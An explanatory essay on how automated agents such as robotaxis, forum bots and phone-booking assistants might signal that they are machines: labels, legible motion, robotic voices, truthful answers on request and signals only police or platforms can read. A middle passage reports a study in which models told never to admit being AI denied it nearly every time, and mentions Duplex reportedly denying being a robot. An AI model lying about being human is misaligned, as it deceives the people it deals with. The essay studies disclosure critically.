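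Labels may also make people too sure that anything without one is human, as optional marker lamps may. On a forum that required labels, the unlabeled automated accounts would be those whose operators ignored the rule, probably including the most harmful ones. A reader who stopped being careful could be harmed more by these accounts than by all the automated accounts before labeling began.

Dennett would use penalties and detection to deter people from hiding that an agent is automated. People could also mark the humans. Stanford HAI thinks that "fully human" service might become a verifiable luxury, and Walsh suggests that if automated cars become better drivers than people, we might mark human drivers as we now mark learners. To test whether labels make readers careless, researchers could show two groups the same undisclosed bots, add labeled bots for only one group, and compare how often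 each group mistakes the undisclosed bots for people.

### Alternatives to a label

Other kinds of signal avoid some of these problems, but none serves all the purposes by itself.

| Signal | Helps people predict the next move | Tells people it is a machine | Helps find who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp or label | Only if they know how such agents behave | Yes | Only if it includes a name or number |
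| Movement that reveals its goal | Yes | No | No |
| Mechanical voice | Only if they know how such agents behave | Yes, once people have learned the sound | No |
| Truthful answer on request | If they have time to ask | Only those who ask | If the answer includes it |
| Signal that only police or platforms can read | No | No, unless they pass it on | Yes, if it includes an identifier |

#### Movement that reveals its goal

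A machine can move in a way that makes its next action clear, whatever people believe is controlling it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that this can conflict with moving as people expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines motion as *predictable* if it matches what observers who already know the goal would expect, and *legible* if observers who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The paper compares this with handwriting, where people write a diary in their usual style with little effort but take more care over a note that someone else has to read.

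Imagine a robot reaching for one of two bottles that stand side by side. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way it could end at either bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, the movement is less expected but soon shows that the robot is after the bottle on the right. Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer's inference with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

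P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

A movement is informative if it is likely given the true goal and unlikely given any other. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a score for a whole movement, which can be written as a sum over moments t:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | movement up to t) ÷ Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments, so a movement scores well if it gives the goal away early.

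The same reasoning applies to a car approaching a crosswalk. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all cars stop for a waiting pedestrian. If every car keeps its speed until the last moment, the pedestrian's best estimate until then is a 50% chance that a given car will stop. If instead 80% of the cars that are going to stop slow down early, and only 10% of the others do, the chance that a car that slows early will stop is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

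Dragan and Srinivasa showed people online videos of a dot, a robot or a human arm moving toward one of two objects, and asked them to stop the video once they knew which object it was. A score that rewarded early, correct answers averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was small, perhaps partly because people disagree about what a robot will do. When the researchers asked five people how they expected the robot to reach, each gave a different answer.

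Too much exaggeration can make the goal less clear. In a further test with 90 people, viewers judged the dot's goal more confidently when its movement was moderately exaggerated than when it was direct or extremely exaggerated. After the extreme version, more of them suspected that the dot was heading for neither object.

Unlike those viewers, a pedestrian also has to move. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports an experiment in which 45 people repeatedly walked past an oncoming robot in a hallway. When the robot made clear which side it would pass on and adapted to the person, the two were on course to pass at a comfortable distance 1.6 seconds before they met. That fell to 0.3 seconds when the robot moved normally and 0.1 seconds when it made its destination clear instead. People in the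 hallway needed to know how to get past the robot, and knowing where it was going was of little use to them.

The benefit persisted among 45 other people who were listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. They were on course to leave a comfortable gap 2.4 seconds in advance when the robot's motion was clearest, compared with 0.8 seconds when it was ordinary, but they didn't rate the robot any better. Goyal and colleagues chose this measure after the experiment, so the result needs confirming. A slow robot in a hallway is also far less dangerous than a car.

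Legible motion also shows only an agent's current plan, which can change. The car that stopped beside the family at the curb appeared to be letting them cross, then drove on. A more obvious stop would have drawn them into the road sooner. A car should therefore slow down early for a pedestrian only if its software will stick to that decision, except when safety requires a change.

#### Sounding like a machine

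In their essay on robotic voices, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI should use a ring modulator, an effect that combines the voice with a low, steady tone. Film and television makers once used it to make actors sound like robots. They argue that a listener could recognize the effect within a second, in any language, while a spoken notice is easy to miss if someone picks up the phone halfway through.

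Readers who listened to the samples were less convinced. Several thought they sounded like a bad connection, so a person on a bad line might be mistaken for a machine. One reader with poor hearing found the stronger version almost too garbled to understand. These are only blog comments, but a listening test that included hard-of-hearing people and poor phone lines could easily check them. Schneier on Security accepts that scammers won't comply, and expects most of the benefit to come from the large companies that supply synthetic voices.

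A mechanical driving style would be harder to standardize, since the observers at the Japanese test track disagreed about what automated braking looks like. A car that drove oddly to be recognizable could also surprise the driver behind it.

#### Answering when asked

Under Stanford HAI's "shibboleth rule", an autonomous agent would have to identify itself only when a person or another agent asked. It would answer with a cryptographic token that named the product and, if the agent could learn, recorded its ownership and training. The rule requires less than Walsh's law at the start of an interaction, but the token would do more to establish who is responsible for the agent.

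Gausen and colleagues want developers to build models that answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. A business can leave an AI label off its website, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that companies selling agent-building platforms generally leave disclosure to their business customers. A truthful model could still play a character and stay in role when asked "Are you my girlfriend?", but it would have to answer "Are you a human?" truthfully.

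Most of the six models tested nearly always admitted to being AI when their instructions only told them to be helpful. Giving a model a name, sex and age pushed the rate below 50% for most of them. When the instructions told the models never to admit being AI, all of them disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time in text, and adding an instruction to always disclose still left the rate below 25%. Newer models may do better, but businesses have good reasons to give an agent a name, and doing so shouldn't make it lie about being AI.

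How often machines admit what they are determines how far a caller's claim to be human can be trusted. Suppose 100 callers, half of them machines, are asked whether they are human, and every person truthfully says yes. If the machines admit what they are half the time, 25 machines and 50 people claim to be human, so 67% of those claims are true. If the machines admit it 99% of the time, 99% of the claims are true.

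Even an honest answer to "Are you a machine?" helps only people who ask. Gausen and colleagues mention kidnapping scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative, and a frightened parent is unlikely to wonder whether the caller is a machine. The question can also offend a human. Stanford HAI notes that people might pretend to be bots to escape blame, which is one reason to require a token that is hard to forge.

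#### Signals for police and platforms

Some signals could be sent only to those who can act on them. A car could transmit its status to police by radio, and websites can already check signed requests from agents. Signals like these would give pedestrians no new reason to exploit the car, and people who rely on agents wouldn't have to announce it to strangers. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) applies a similar idea to movement, planning paths that some observers can read and others can't.

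When an agent signals what it is only to certain recipients, such as a platform, everyone else still has to guess and depends on those recipients to use the information fairly. A platform might use it to find the operator of an abusive account, or to shut out a competitor's agent. Selective signals are therefore better suited to establishing who is responsible for an agent than to informing bystanders.

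### A robotaxi at a crossing

A pedestrian has a second or two to decide whether to step in front of a robotaxi, and a wrong guess can cause an injury. The pedestrian most needs to predict what the car will do, so the car should slow early if it is going to stop, and stay stopped while the person crosses. A lamp marking the car as automated adds little to that decision, and it could encourage people to step out if they believe automated cars always yield.

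The case for a lamp showing that a car is driving itself is stronger for police, who need to know whether anyone on board should be watching the road. They could get this from a radio signal, but a lamp also helps a driver who wonders why the car ahead has stopped. A pedestrian's right to know seems weak at a crossing, since people don't expect to learn who is driving each passing car. After a near miss, the pedestrian needs an identifying number on the car that is large enough to read.

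### An agent arguing in a public forum

Readers of a debate rely on what commenters claim to have lived through, even though they don't have to predict a commenter's next move within a second. Their right to know whether a commenter is automated is much stronger here, and a visible label on every post is the best way to respect it. Most readers never reply, so disclosure on request wouldn't reach them. A signal visible only to moderators would help them enforce a ban on AI comments, but it wouldn't inform readers on forums that allow such comments.

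Labeling an agent as automated may make a good argument less persuasive, but this mainly hurts operators who were relying on readers to mistake the agent for a person. A forum should use a different label for someone who wrote the argument and had software translate it, because that person can answer for the claims. If an agent argues for a company or a campaign, readers also need to know which one, since they can't tell from the word "automated" whose interests the agent serves.

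### An agent booking a table

Little is at stake when an agent phones a restaurant, and it takes only a few seconds to say "I'm an automated assistant calling for Ms. Lee." The staff also learn from this that a particular person wants the table. Some may still hang up, which would be hardest on customers who use an agent because they can't easily make the call themselves. A company that makes such calls could compare how often staff hang up after different wordings.

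Disclosure only on request is a weaker choice because busy restaurant staff are unlikely to ask and may not believe the answer. Stanford HAI cites 2019 tests by The New York Times in which Google's Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot, but call-center staff were making some Duplex calls at the time, so the caller may have been a person telling the truth. The restaurant most needs a way to reach the customer if nobody turns up, and a name and phone number provide that whether a person or a program made the call.
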